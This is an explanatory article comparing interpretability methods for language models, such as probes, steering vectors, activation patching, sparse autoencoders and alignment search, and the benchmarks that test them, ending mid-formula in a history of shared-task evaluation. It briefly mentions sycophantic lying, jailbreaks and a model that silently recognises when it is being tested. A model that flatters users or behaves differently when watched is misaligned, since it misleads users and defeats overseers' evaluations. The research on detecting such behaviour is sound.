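# Why rival interpretability paradigms are rarely tested against each other head to head

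## Probing, representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, beyond what their outputs show. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are hard to study this way because a training procedure sets the billions of numbers that determine their behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people choose how a model learns but not what it learns.

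Much of the research on the internals of language models belongs to one of three traditions. Probing trains small classifiers to read a property from a model's internal state. Representation engineering looks for directions in that state that represent concepts, then uses them to read or change behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain behaviour by the computations that produce it. Each is a paradigm, meaning a family of methods together with its questions, standards of evidence and the researchers who share them.

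Researchers in probing, representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability offer their methods for similar purposes, such as detecting when a model asserts something it represents as false, but they rarely test those methods on the same task with the same metric. The question of whether a model represents a given sentence as true can illustrate how all of these methods work.

### Activations and the running example

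A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention blocks carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks process each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector that was already there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update, in simplified form, as

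x(next layer) = x + attention output + feed-forward output

and the running total is the "residual stream". An activation, written h below, is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. Since blocks only add to the stream, a researcher can treat any activation as a sum of contributions from earlier components, which makes it possible to trace who contributed what.

Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) is the natural starting point for the question about truth. They wrote sets of simple statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and fed them to Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They used "truth" to mean only the factual correctness of uncontroversial sentences, so their results cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". The models are old, but the study remains useful because it applied a probe, a steering vector and a patching experiment to the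 same kind of statements.

### Probing

A probe is the simplest of these tools. The researcher runs labelled statements through the model, saves one activation per statement, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the activation. The model itself stays frozen. A linear probe, the usual kind, computes

p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a weight vector with as many entries as h, b is a constant, and the dot product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The logistic function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The vector w sets a flat boundary in activation space, with "true" on one side and "false" on the other. Marks and Tegmark took h at the punctuation mark that ends each statement (at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model), trained the probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%.

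Accuracy on the held-out statements measures how well a simple rule can recover the label from the activation. A probe could succeed by picking up something that merely correlates with truth in the training sentences, so transfer to different material is the more informative test. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller scored above 95% on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell probable from improbable text. Those did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes had found more than plausibility. In one such case, the model rates "France" as the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in".

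Other transfers fail badly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual sentences and found near-perfect performance from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, the same probes ranked negated versions of those sentences almost exactly backwards. Their AUROC, the chance that a random true statement outscores a random false one, was close to 0, where guessing would give 0.5. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early-layer probes may have detected a feature like "these two words are closely associated", an explanation Marks and Tegmark raised for a similar pattern. Such a feature would correlate with truth in sentences like "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in their negated versions.

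*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests linear probes on a wider range of material. The probes carried over well between most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. The paper proposes that broad and narrow truth directions coexist in the same model. If so, the phrase "the truth probe" is misleading, because the direction a probe finds depends on its training sentences.

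Even a probe that transfers everywhere shows only that information is present in the activation, not that the model uses it. The classifier may also have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activation. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that many early probing methods appeared to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. Researchers therefore run control tasks, such as training the same probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can memorise.

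### Representation engineering

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the second paradigm its name and describes it as a top-down approach. Researchers start with a high-level concept such as honesty and look for the pattern across the whole activation that goes with it, rather than studying individual neurons. The work has two halves, reading a representation and using it to control the model. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), treats these as successive steps.

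The basic recipe for reading needs no training at all. Collect activations for true statements and for false ones, average each set, and subtract:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The resulting difference-in-means vector v points from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, and the dot product v · h scores how far a new activation h lies in that direction. Zou and colleagues mostly used a variant that finds the direction without labels. They put stimuli into a template that asks about the amount of a concept, took the activation at the last token, computed differences between pairs, and kept the direction along which those differences vary most (the first principal component). Between 5 and 128 stimuli were typically enough. They still used labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

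Control, or steering, uses the vector to edit the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The size of α sets how strongly h is pushed, and its sign sets whether the push is towards "true" (positive) or "false" (negative). The remaining layers then use h' in place of h. Zou and colleagues also describe projection, which removes the component of h along v.

A difference in means and a logistic-regression probe can both classify well and still point in different directions. Suppose, in two dimensions, that truth runs due east and an unrelated feature varies a great deal along the north-east diagonal. A classifier does better by ignoring variation along that diagonal, so its best weight vector points towards the south-east. That vector separates true from false very well, but adding it to an activation moves the activation about as far south as east, and the southward movement has nothing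 to do with truth. The difference in means still points east, provided the unrelated feature is balanced between the true and false sets.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether this matters in real models. They showed a model two translation statements marked TRUE or FALSE and then a third, unmarked one, shifted the activations along a direction, and measured how far the model's answer moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions learned from statements about cities, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference in means scored 0.77, although both probes classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the difference in means, and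 logistic regression was better at turning true statements false, scoring 0.99 against 0.89. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a direction steers a model, but which direction steers best varies with the model.

Steering results can also mislead, because a vector can change behaviour in the expected way and still represent the wrong concept. In the same experiment, a difference-in-means vector learned from probable and improbable text, with no true or false statements in it, scored 0.70 in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the vector got this score because the true translations in the test set were also the probable ones.

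Zou and colleagues sort the evidence for a direction into four kinds. Correlation shows that a direction predicts the concept, and manipulation shows that pushing activations along it changes behaviour. Termination experiments remove the direction and look for a loss of ability, which tests whether it is necessary. Recovery experiments put it back after a complete removal, which tests whether it is sufficient. They rely mainly on correlation and manipulation in their paper.

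### Circuits and activation patching

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" from looser ones. In the narrow sense, which explains the methods best, the term means research that finds the causal mechanisms between a network's input and its output. In the looser senses, it covers any study of a model's internals or names a particular community.

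Its basic experiment is activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention. Suppose a model correctly completes "4 × (1 + 2) =" with 12 and "5 × (3 + 3) =" with 30, and a researcher suspects that one activation stores the sum of the numbers in brackets. To test this, the researcher runs the first prompt again but overwrites that activation with its value from the second. If the suspicion is right, the model should now multiply 4 by 6 and answer 24. Neither original prompt has that answer, so copying an answer from one run to the other could not produce it. One success is weak evidence, but the evidence gets stronger if the prediction holds for many pairs of prompts.

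Marks and Tegmark used patching to look for where the model might represent truth. They ran a prompt containing "The city of Toronto is in Canada", saved every activation, and then ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". In the second run, they replaced one activation at a time with its saved counterpart, for each layer and position, and recorded how far the model shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. Three groups of activations mattered. The first was over the city's name and probably encodes which city it is. The second was over the final word of the statement and its full stop. The third held the answer the model was about to output. The probes and steering vectors above use the second group, so the choice of where to probe came from a mechanistic method.

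A map of locations is still short of a circuit. Zhang and colleagues describe a model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges carry signals between them. A circuit is a subset of that graph, and it counts as faithful if the model still produces the behaviour when researchers disable everything outside it. Testing every edge by patching is slow. One automated procedure, ACDC, prunes edges step by step and keeps those whose removal hurts. A cheaper one, edge attribution patching, estimates each edge's effect as

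score(u → v) ≈ (change in u's output between the two prompts) · (sensitivity of the result to v's input)

which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all edges together. The score is a linear approximation, so researchers usually confirm the surviving edges by real patching.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) worked out a full mechanism for truth in a deliberately tiny one-layer transformer. Each text had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. Either both attributes were correct or both were random. At the first attribute, the trained model recalls the correct attribute from the subject, adds it to the residual stream, and subtracts the attribute actually stated. It does the same in mirror image for the subject. If the statement is true, the terms cancel. With all coefficients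 set to 1, a true statement leaves a remainder of length 0 and a false one a remainder of length 2. Layer normalisation, which rescales the whole vector to a fixed length, then converts this difference in length into a difference in direction, which a linear probe can find. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation no linear boundary exists at that position.

They also offer a reason why training would produce such a thing. False claims cluster. In a corpus of annotated news articles, two certainly false event mentions turned up in the same article about twice as often as chance predicts, so a model that notices one falsehood can better predict the text that follows. Experiments on pretrained models are consistent with this account, but the mechanism has been worked out only in the toy model. In this paradigm, the most complete explanations often come from small systems or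 narrow behaviours.

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching needs something to patch, and single neurons are often poor units because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions in the same space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that tries to pull these features apart. In a standard version it computes

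a = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns the activation h into a much longer list a of feature strengths, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The second line, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activation from a. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

whose first term punishes errors in the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the feature strengths and so pushes most of them to zero, with λ setting the balance. Zhang and colleagues report that a is typically 16 to 128 times as long as h. For an activation of 4,000 numbers that means between 64,000 and 512,000 features. Each feature has its own direction in the decoder, and the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of the few directions that are switched on.

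SAEs are trained without labels, so the researcher gets a dictionary of unnamed features and has to work out what each stands for, for instance by reading the texts that activate it. This suits a search for concepts nobody thought to look for, the use recommended by *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). It suits the truth question less well, since nothing guarantees that one feature will correspond to truth. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) addressed this by adding labels. It asked a model whether various claims were correct, passed the activation just before the answer through an SAE, and trained a logistic-regression probe on the feature strengths, with a penalty that kept the number of features small.

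SAEs introduce errors of their own. Their reconstructions never exactly match the original activations, some features never activate, and broad features can absorb narrower ones. Researchers who use SAE features as the nodes of a circuit also have to include the part of the activation that the features don't explain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) added this reconstruction error back at every layer to keep the model's computation intact. Between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example then received a non-zero score, whereas a circuit made of Gemma-2-2B's ordinary components has 234 candidates.

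### Distributed alignment search

Unlike an SAE, distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a hypothesis, which is an ordinary step-by-step algorithm that the model might be implementing. It then searches the activations for where one of the algorithm's variables is represented. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where".

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q". Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of p and q. The first neuron can be patched by running the network on p = 0, q = 1 and replacing that neuron's value with its value from p = 1, q = 1. If the neuron stored p, the output would flip to true. Instead, the output is 0.60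 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is below zero, so the network still answers false. The answer does flip if the pair of neurons is rotated back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is swapped, and the pair is rotated forward again, because p is stored along a direction that combines both neurons.

In a large model nobody knows the right rotation, and DAS learns it. With s for the activation from the other input, the intervention is

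h' = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

where R picks out a subspace, a small set of perpendicular directions. It replaces the part of h inside that subspace and leaves the rest alone. The hypothesised algorithm supplies the training labels: change the variable in the algorithm, and see what the answer ought to become. Gradient descent then adjusts R, with the model frozen, until the patched model gives those answers. For the truth example, the variable would be "is this statement correct?", the base input the Chicago sentence, the source the Toronto sentence, and the target answer TRUE. The final score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which model and algorithm agree.

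On a task that asks whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way, Geiger and colleagues used DAS to reach scores of up to 1.00 for an algorithm that computes both comparisons, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. They also reported two reasons for caution. In untrained networks with random weights, DAS could not raise the score when the networks were small, but it could when the hidden layers were very large, because there was so much random structure to search. And in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a variable meaning "this word entails that word" got a perfect score, but a second analysis found that this reflected little more than the stored identities of the two words.

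### What the methods need, what they return and where they overlap

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Does it change activations? | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | No | An accuracy score and a weight vector |
| Difference in means, with steering | Two contrasting sets of examples | Only in the steering step | A vector, and a change in behaviour |
| Activation patching | Matched pairs of inputs and an output to watch | Yes | An effect size for each location |
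| Circuit discovery | Matched pairs of inputs and an output to watch | Yes, or estimates the effect from gradients | A subgraph of the model |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large stock of unlabelled activations | No | A dictionary of unnamed features |
| DAS | A hypothesised algorithm and the answers it predicts | Yes | A subspace and an accuracy score for swaps |

The third column roughly separates correlational from causal evidence. Zhang and colleagues rate probing as weak causal evidence and patching and circuit discovery as strong, though they note that an intervention can introduce artefacts of its own. The division between supervised and unsupervised methods is blurry. Patching uses no labels in the ordinary sense, but someone has to choose Toronto and Chicago, and that choice already encodes the concept.

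The paradigms also overlap in practice. A probe's weights form a vector, so they can go into the steering equation, as Marks and Tegmark showed. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) likewise used labelled answers to find directions in individual attention heads, then shifted activations along them to make a model more truthful. Each SAE feature is a weight vector followed by a cut-off at zero, so an SAE is a very large set of unlabelled linear probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe class it that way. A weighted sum of SAE features can also serve as the steering vector v.

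DAS is harder to classify. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis, which makes it mechanistic, but it learns from labels as a probe does. If the subspace is a single direction r of length 1, the DAS equation becomes h' = h + αr with α = r · s − r · h. This is the steering equation with a strength that depends on the two inputs.

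A logistic-regression probe, a difference in means, an SAE feature and a one-dimensional DAS subspace are all directions in the same activation space, so a researcher could use each one to classify the same statements or flip the same model answer. A circuit is instead a subgraph, and the researcher would first need a further step to turn it into a prediction or an edit.

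## What counts as a head-to-head test

When Marks and Tegmark compared a logistic-regression probe with a difference in means, they kept the training statements, the model and the score the same for both. Few comparisons between paradigms are that clean. As a working definition, a head-to-head test is a comparison that meets six conditions:

1. The methods come from at least two paradigms.
2. They work on the same model and the same task.
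3. They have access to the same data and the same labels.
4. Each method gets a comparable amount of tuning.
5. One score, chosen before the results are in, decides the ranking.
6. A simple baseline takes the same test.

Holding the task constant can be difficult. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Patching also needs a second sentence, and the choice of that sentence can change the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, not whether it produces the right name. *MIB* therefore gives each item a fixed second sentence.

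Researchers need to choose the score and its settings before the test, because changing even a minor setting afterwards can reverse the ranking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined a score for SAEs that involves switching off a chosen number of features, using artificial data whose true features are known. Better SAEs tended to score higher when 10 features were switched off (a rank correlation of 0.65 with true quality) but lower when 500 were switched off (−0.64).

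Comparing a method with a baseline shows whether looking inside the model was worth the effort. Barez and colleagues complain that many interpretability papers lack adequate comparisons with behavioural methods, random activations or single neurons.

### Hard cases

A test that sets a probe trained on labels against an SAE trained without them may not be fair. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) made this comparison for concept detection and steering. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples, while the SAE features already existed, with names written by a language model. The SAEs did worse on both tasks, but they had advantages too. They had trained on a vast number of unlabelled activations, and *AxBench* took its concepts from the names of SAE features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to match it.

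One remedy is to let the SAE's user choose a feature with the help of labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) searched for SAE features that activate on Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and steered with those. The features came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, but did worse than prompting. Labels clearly help, but the near-tie with LoRA is weaker evidence because the two methods were not tested on the same task. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after filtering for features likely to steer well, and took the LoRA figure from AxBench, which used other concepts.

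Another option is to use the supervised method as a reference point. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) evaluates SAEs against feature dictionaries computed with knowledge of the relevant concepts. The comparison measures how much an SAE loses by working without labels, so a lower score need not count as a defeat for SAEs.

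A head-to-head test of probes and SAEs is fair when labels exist and both methods are allowed to use them. It provides little evidence about the search for unlabelled concepts, which needs a separate test.

A probe can also take SAE features as its input, as in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, and then the score can't be credited to either paradigm alone. To check whether the SAE adds anything, one can train a probe on the raw activations with the same labels. The result depends on how many inputs the probe may use. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) allowed only a handful, and SAE features easily beat the same number of raw activation entries, which reached an accuracy of 0.65. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE features with plain logistic regression. By Chanin's account, the SAE probes did worse when data were scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test material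 differed from the training material. Limiting the inputs favors SAEs, because their training pushes them to pack a concept into few features. The limit makes sense if the goal is to read what the probe relies on, but if the goal is only a good detector, the unrestricted probe is the right comparison.

In AxBench, prompting steered the model better than every internal method, but Jørgensen and Hansen object that this baseline can seem unfair because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. The objection matters little to a user who only wants a certain kind of output and doesn't care why the prompt works. The result still ranks the internal methods against each other, and it leaves open questions that prompting can't settle, such as which activations carry a concept. It also applies only to ordinary instructions. Wu and colleagues name jailbreaks, inputs that get around a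 model's instructions or training, as a weakness of prompting and finetuning, so a steering test with hostile users might come out differently.

The last hard case is a comparison in which one method's advocates did all the tuning. Wu and colleagues entered a new method of their own, ReFT-r1, and it was the only internal method that could compete with prompting and finetuning at steering. They split the test instructions into halves, chose the steering strength on one half and reported the score on the other. This stops a method from winning by a lucky choice of strength, but it doesn't remove the advantage of knowing one's own method best. Jørgensen and Hansen, who argue for SAEs, tried 20 strengths for each SAE feature separately, whereas by their account AxBench had used one strength for all features. Such a comparison should count if the methods are tuned equally and the tuning is documented,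 but its result is provisional until the losing method's advocates have tuned it themselves.

One way to reduce the problem is to fix tuning choices before scoring. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten linear probes with other interpretability methods on a model that can recognise a test without saying so. The researchers chose each probe's layer using held-out text from a different model, the base model, and froze that choice before scoring. Another way is to let each method's supporters tune it, as Mueller and colleagues do. Anyone can submit to their two MIB leaderboards, which rank entries on test items that submitters cannot see.

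### SAEBench

Many benchmarks compare methods within one family, which is easier because the methods return the same kind of object. SAEBench is the standard suite for SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs in seven designs and three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features). They trained them on activations from the middle layers of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order for every SAE.

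The suite has eight metrics. One measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Another measures whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict when it will fire. The rest test whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, whether a narrow feature has absorbed part of a broad one, and whether a researcher can remove or change one concept without disturbing others. RAVEL, which began as a separate benchmark in 2024, tests the last of these. The researcher edits SAE features so that the model places Paris in Japan, then checks that it still gives French as the city's language. The score averages how well the edit worked and how well it avoided side effects.

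Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail at once, did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual sparsity of 40 to 200 active features. They did slightly worse than two simpler designs at reconstructing activations, which is what most SAE papers had measured. Karvonen and colleagues declined to combine the metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary, so SAEBench names no overall winner even among SAEs.

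SAEBench includes other paradigms only as reference points. Karvonen and colleagues ran a variant of DAS on RAVEL to show what a good score looks like, and it reached 0.87. The DAS variant trained for ten passes over the data, while the procedure for selecting SAE features trained for only two, so the comparison fails the tuning condition. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

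Chanin, who also helped create SAEBench, later audited six of its metrics and advised against using two. The first, spurious correlation removal, is the score whose ranking reversed on artificial data, and it also placed a perfect artificial SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. The second, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off one concept's features harms only that concept. With the largest number of features switched off, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made them worse. Spurious correlation removal was also one of the two metrics on which Karvonen and colleagues saw the clearest lead for Matryoshka-style designs, about 30–40%. They reported that lead with 20 features switched off. In Chanin's test, the score tracked true quality with 10 features switched off but moved opposite to it with 50 or more.

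The remaining metrics did better, but not well enough to rank similar SAEs reliably. When Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE from several random starting points, only 7 of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the versions. Most of his audit used a single language model, so the exact figures may not hold for others. Still, a benchmark with shared data and code can't compare methods reliably if its scores are mostly noise.

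### RepBench

*RepBench* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) standardises the data for representation engineering. It collects 13,427 papers about benchmarks, sorts what those benchmarks are supposed to measure into 182 categories, and assembles 44,387 texts from 337 public datasets for 94 of the categories. Each of these 94 draws on at least two datasets, so a researcher can learn a direction from some datasets and test it on one left out. This guards against a direction that only tracks one dataset's formatting.

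Li and colleagues ran four methods on all 94 categories in 12 models, which gives 1,128 comparisons.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.814 | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 0.808 | 46% |
| First principal component | 0.764 | 16% |
| J-Lens | 0.662 | 12% |

J-Lens interprets an activation using an estimate of its effect on the model's final layer. The difference in means has the best average score, but logistic regression wins far more often. The 0.006 gap between them means little, because each method's score comes from the depth where it did best.

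Li and colleagues also made one comparison with an SAE, on Gemma-2-9B-IT, with all methods applied to the same layer. They used the training labels to choose the best of 16,000 SAE features, then tested it on the held-out dataset. It scored 0.678, against 0.779 for the difference in means and 0.775 for logistic regression. The complaint about labels doesn't apply here, since every method could use them. But the test didn't give the SAE its best chance, because a single feature had to represent categories as broad as "causal reasoning and inference".

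RepBench's main weakness is the meaning of its categories. The negative examples for a category are texts from other categories, so a method can score well by telling a maths problem from a question about stereotypes. For "social pragmatic alignment", the sample record printed by Li and colleagues contains only a pointer to a file and no readable text, yet the difference-in-means method averages 0.91 on that category. In a related test, they measured how often a category's texts from one group of datasets could be matched to its texts from another. Matching succeeded 12.0% of the time with activations, 10.1% with simple word counts and 1.0% with random grouping, so much of the signal evidently comes from surface features of the text.

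The data do work for steering. Li and colleagues used them in place of the original data in two published methods and changed nothing else. Directions for refusing or complying with requests produced the intended behaviour on 82–91% of prompts, compared with 99–100% for the original data. A direction for hallucination kept 78% of its original effect.

RepBench does compare methods across paradigms, since logistic regression is a probe, but the paradigms differ only slightly. It mainly compares ways of reading a direction from the same labelled activations, and mechanistic methods barely feature.

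### How rare the tests are

People who build benchmarks have described the gap in similar terms. According to Wu and colleagues, two groups noted in 2024 that tests of steering covered only a few methods at toy scale. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues wrote that no benchmark allowed direct comparisons between proposed methods for steering and detection. Mueller and colleagues found the same year that existing benchmarks either stayed within one class of methods or covered specific tasks and models. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still counted shared benchmarks among the field's open problems. They noted that researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity, circuits by faithfulness, and steering vectors by changes in behaviour, although all three can steer a model.

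These statements are not based on counts, and most come from people introducing a benchmark or an evaluation framework, who have a reason to stress what is missing. Looking at the benchmarks themselves is a better check. The table includes two more that cover only SAEs: *CE-Bench* (2025) and *SynthSAEBench*, the source of Chanin's artificial data.

| Benchmark | Paradigms it compares | Conditions it meets | Conditions it misses or meets in part |
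|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (January 2025) | Probing, representation engineering and SAEs | Same models and tasks; one score per task; prompting and finetuning as baselines | Labels (supervised methods train on them, SAEs do not); tuning (disputed) |
| SAEBench (March 2025) | SAEs, with DAS as a reference on one metric | Same models and data; a simple baseline | Two paradigms; one score |
| MIB (2025) | Mechanistic methods only: circuits on one track, SAEs and DAS on another | Same models, tasks and data; scores fixed for each track; raw neurons as a baseline for features | Two paradigms |
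| CE-Bench (September 2025) | SAEs | Same task | Two paradigms |
| SynthSAEBench (2026) | SAEs | Same artificial data, with known features | Two paradigms |
| RepBench (July 2026) | Probing and representation engineering, with an SAE on one model | Same models, data and labels; one score | Tuning (depth chosen after scoring); baseline (only in a side test) |

Of these six, only AxBench includes all three paradigms in its main tests, and SAE proponents dispute how it handles labels and tuning. MIB would too if SAEs and DAS counted as separate paradigms, which they arguably are because DAS learns from labels. Outside the table, CausalGym compares methods on linguistic tasks, and AuditBench and Pando compare them on finding hidden behaviour.

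Head-to-head tests could fairly be called rare at the end of 2024. By late 2026, "rare" is too strong for detecting and steering concepts, where researchers can use public data and published scores to compare a new method with strong baselines. Tests that meet all six conditions are still rare, especially for circuits, which none of the six benchmarks scores against a probe or a steering vector.

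## How shared tasks made rival methods comparable in other fields

Speech recognition, machine translation and computer vision all went through periods when rival camps could not settle whose approach worked better. All three came to rely on the common task method. An organiser publishes training data, and competitors use it to learn a prediction rule. A referee then scores each rule automatically on test data the competitors have never seen. A sponsor pays for the data and the scoring, and may reward the winner. In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho calls this the "crucial but unappreciated" methodology behind the success of predictive modelling, and credits the name "Common Task Framework" to the computational linguist Mark Liberman.

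Most modern benchmarks are looser. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The list does not include a referee, and researchers can usually download the evaluation data, so nothing stops them from tuning a method on it.

### Speech recognition and machine translation

The method began as a response to a loss of trust. In 1966 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, led a pessimistic report on machine translation for the US National Academies. Three years later he published a much harsher letter about speech recognition, comparing its appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". He also complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons,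 and that nobody learned anything definite from them. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Liberman says that no US research money went to either subject from 1975 to 1986, and he blames Pierce's criticisms.

The rest of AI had similar trouble judging its own work. Koch and Peterson (2024) reconstructed this history from archives and 45 interviews in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. For decades DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave large grants to a few elite groups with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the results, so some judged a project by how nervous the speaker looked. The researchers could not agree on how to judge the work either. Some wanted theories that resembled the brain, some wanted theories that resembled the mind, and others valued simplicity or formal logic. John McCarthy, who led the logic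 camp, said that the groups had become "separate empires".

Researchers gave demonstrations instead of running tests. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), one researcher recalls that the usual performance metric in that period was "Oh my God it does that?"

DARPA's solution was to pay for measured results. Koch and Peterson credit the programme manager Allen Sears with proposing a contest in 1985 and his colleague Charles Wayne with running the first one in 1987, while Liberman gives Wayne most of the credit. Entrants' systems had to transcribe recordings the entrants had not heard before, and were scored on the share of words they got right. The winner would get the grant, but everyone had to share their methods. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body with no system of its own in the contest, came to do the scoring. Some researchers resented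 the arrangement, and one told Liberman that it was like being back in first grade.

Two paradigms competed in the 1987 contest. A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which estimates from data how likely one sound or word is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Most people were surprised when the statistical model won, though its margin was small enough that it could have been luck. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won decisively.

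Word accuracy was a crude score that counted trivial and crucial words equally and did not measure grammar or meaning. The result therefore did not refute any theory of language, but it did show which approach transcribed speech better, a question that years of argument had not settled.

According to Liberman, researchers who had objected to the contests' two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, because with a fixed score they could see at once whether a change had helped. Groups without DARPA money also joined the contests to get access to the data and the discussion.

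### ImageNet

The 2012 ImageNet challenge tested rival computer vision paradigms on the same task. Its academic organisers gave entrants more than a million labelled photographs and asked them to name the main object in new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories. Each entry could make five guesses per photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong. AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won with an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which used image features designed by hand, had an error rate of 26.2%.

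Few people in machine learning had expected this. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that the mainstream regarded deep networks as computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet's design as almost identical to that of a 1989 network, except that AlexNet had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Graphics cards made training at that size feasible, and ImageNet supplied enough images.

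The field switched to deep learning within about a year. Most entries to the 2013 challenge used deep networks like AlexNet, and that year Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to deep learning. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates from 90,000 papers at 14 leading AI venues and found that the rate for deep learning began to rise rapidly in 2013, while the rates for the other methods they tracked stayed flat.

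In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that deep learning carried a stigma that only striking results on a benchmark people already understood could overcome. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without ImageNet. That is hard to test, and Koch and Peterson note that neural networks were improving on other vision datasets and on language at the same time. But their lead on ImageNet was so large that supporters of rival methods could not easily explain it away.

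Moritz Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* collects evidence that ImageNet's rankings were not specific to that dataset. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When they retrained the main architectures of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The accuracy figures did not carry over, so Hardt treats rankings as the main thing a benchmark provides. Most of this evidence comes from ranking neural networks against each other, so it is weaker support for the 2012 comparison between paradigms.

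### The metric-learning re-test

Shared data alone does not make a comparison fair. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together and dissimilar ones far apart, so that a search with one photograph of a bird returns others of the same species. Rival methods differ mainly in their loss, the quantity that training minimises. Two classic ones date from 2006. The contrastive loss is

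max(0, d_same − m_same) + max(0, m_diff − d_diff)

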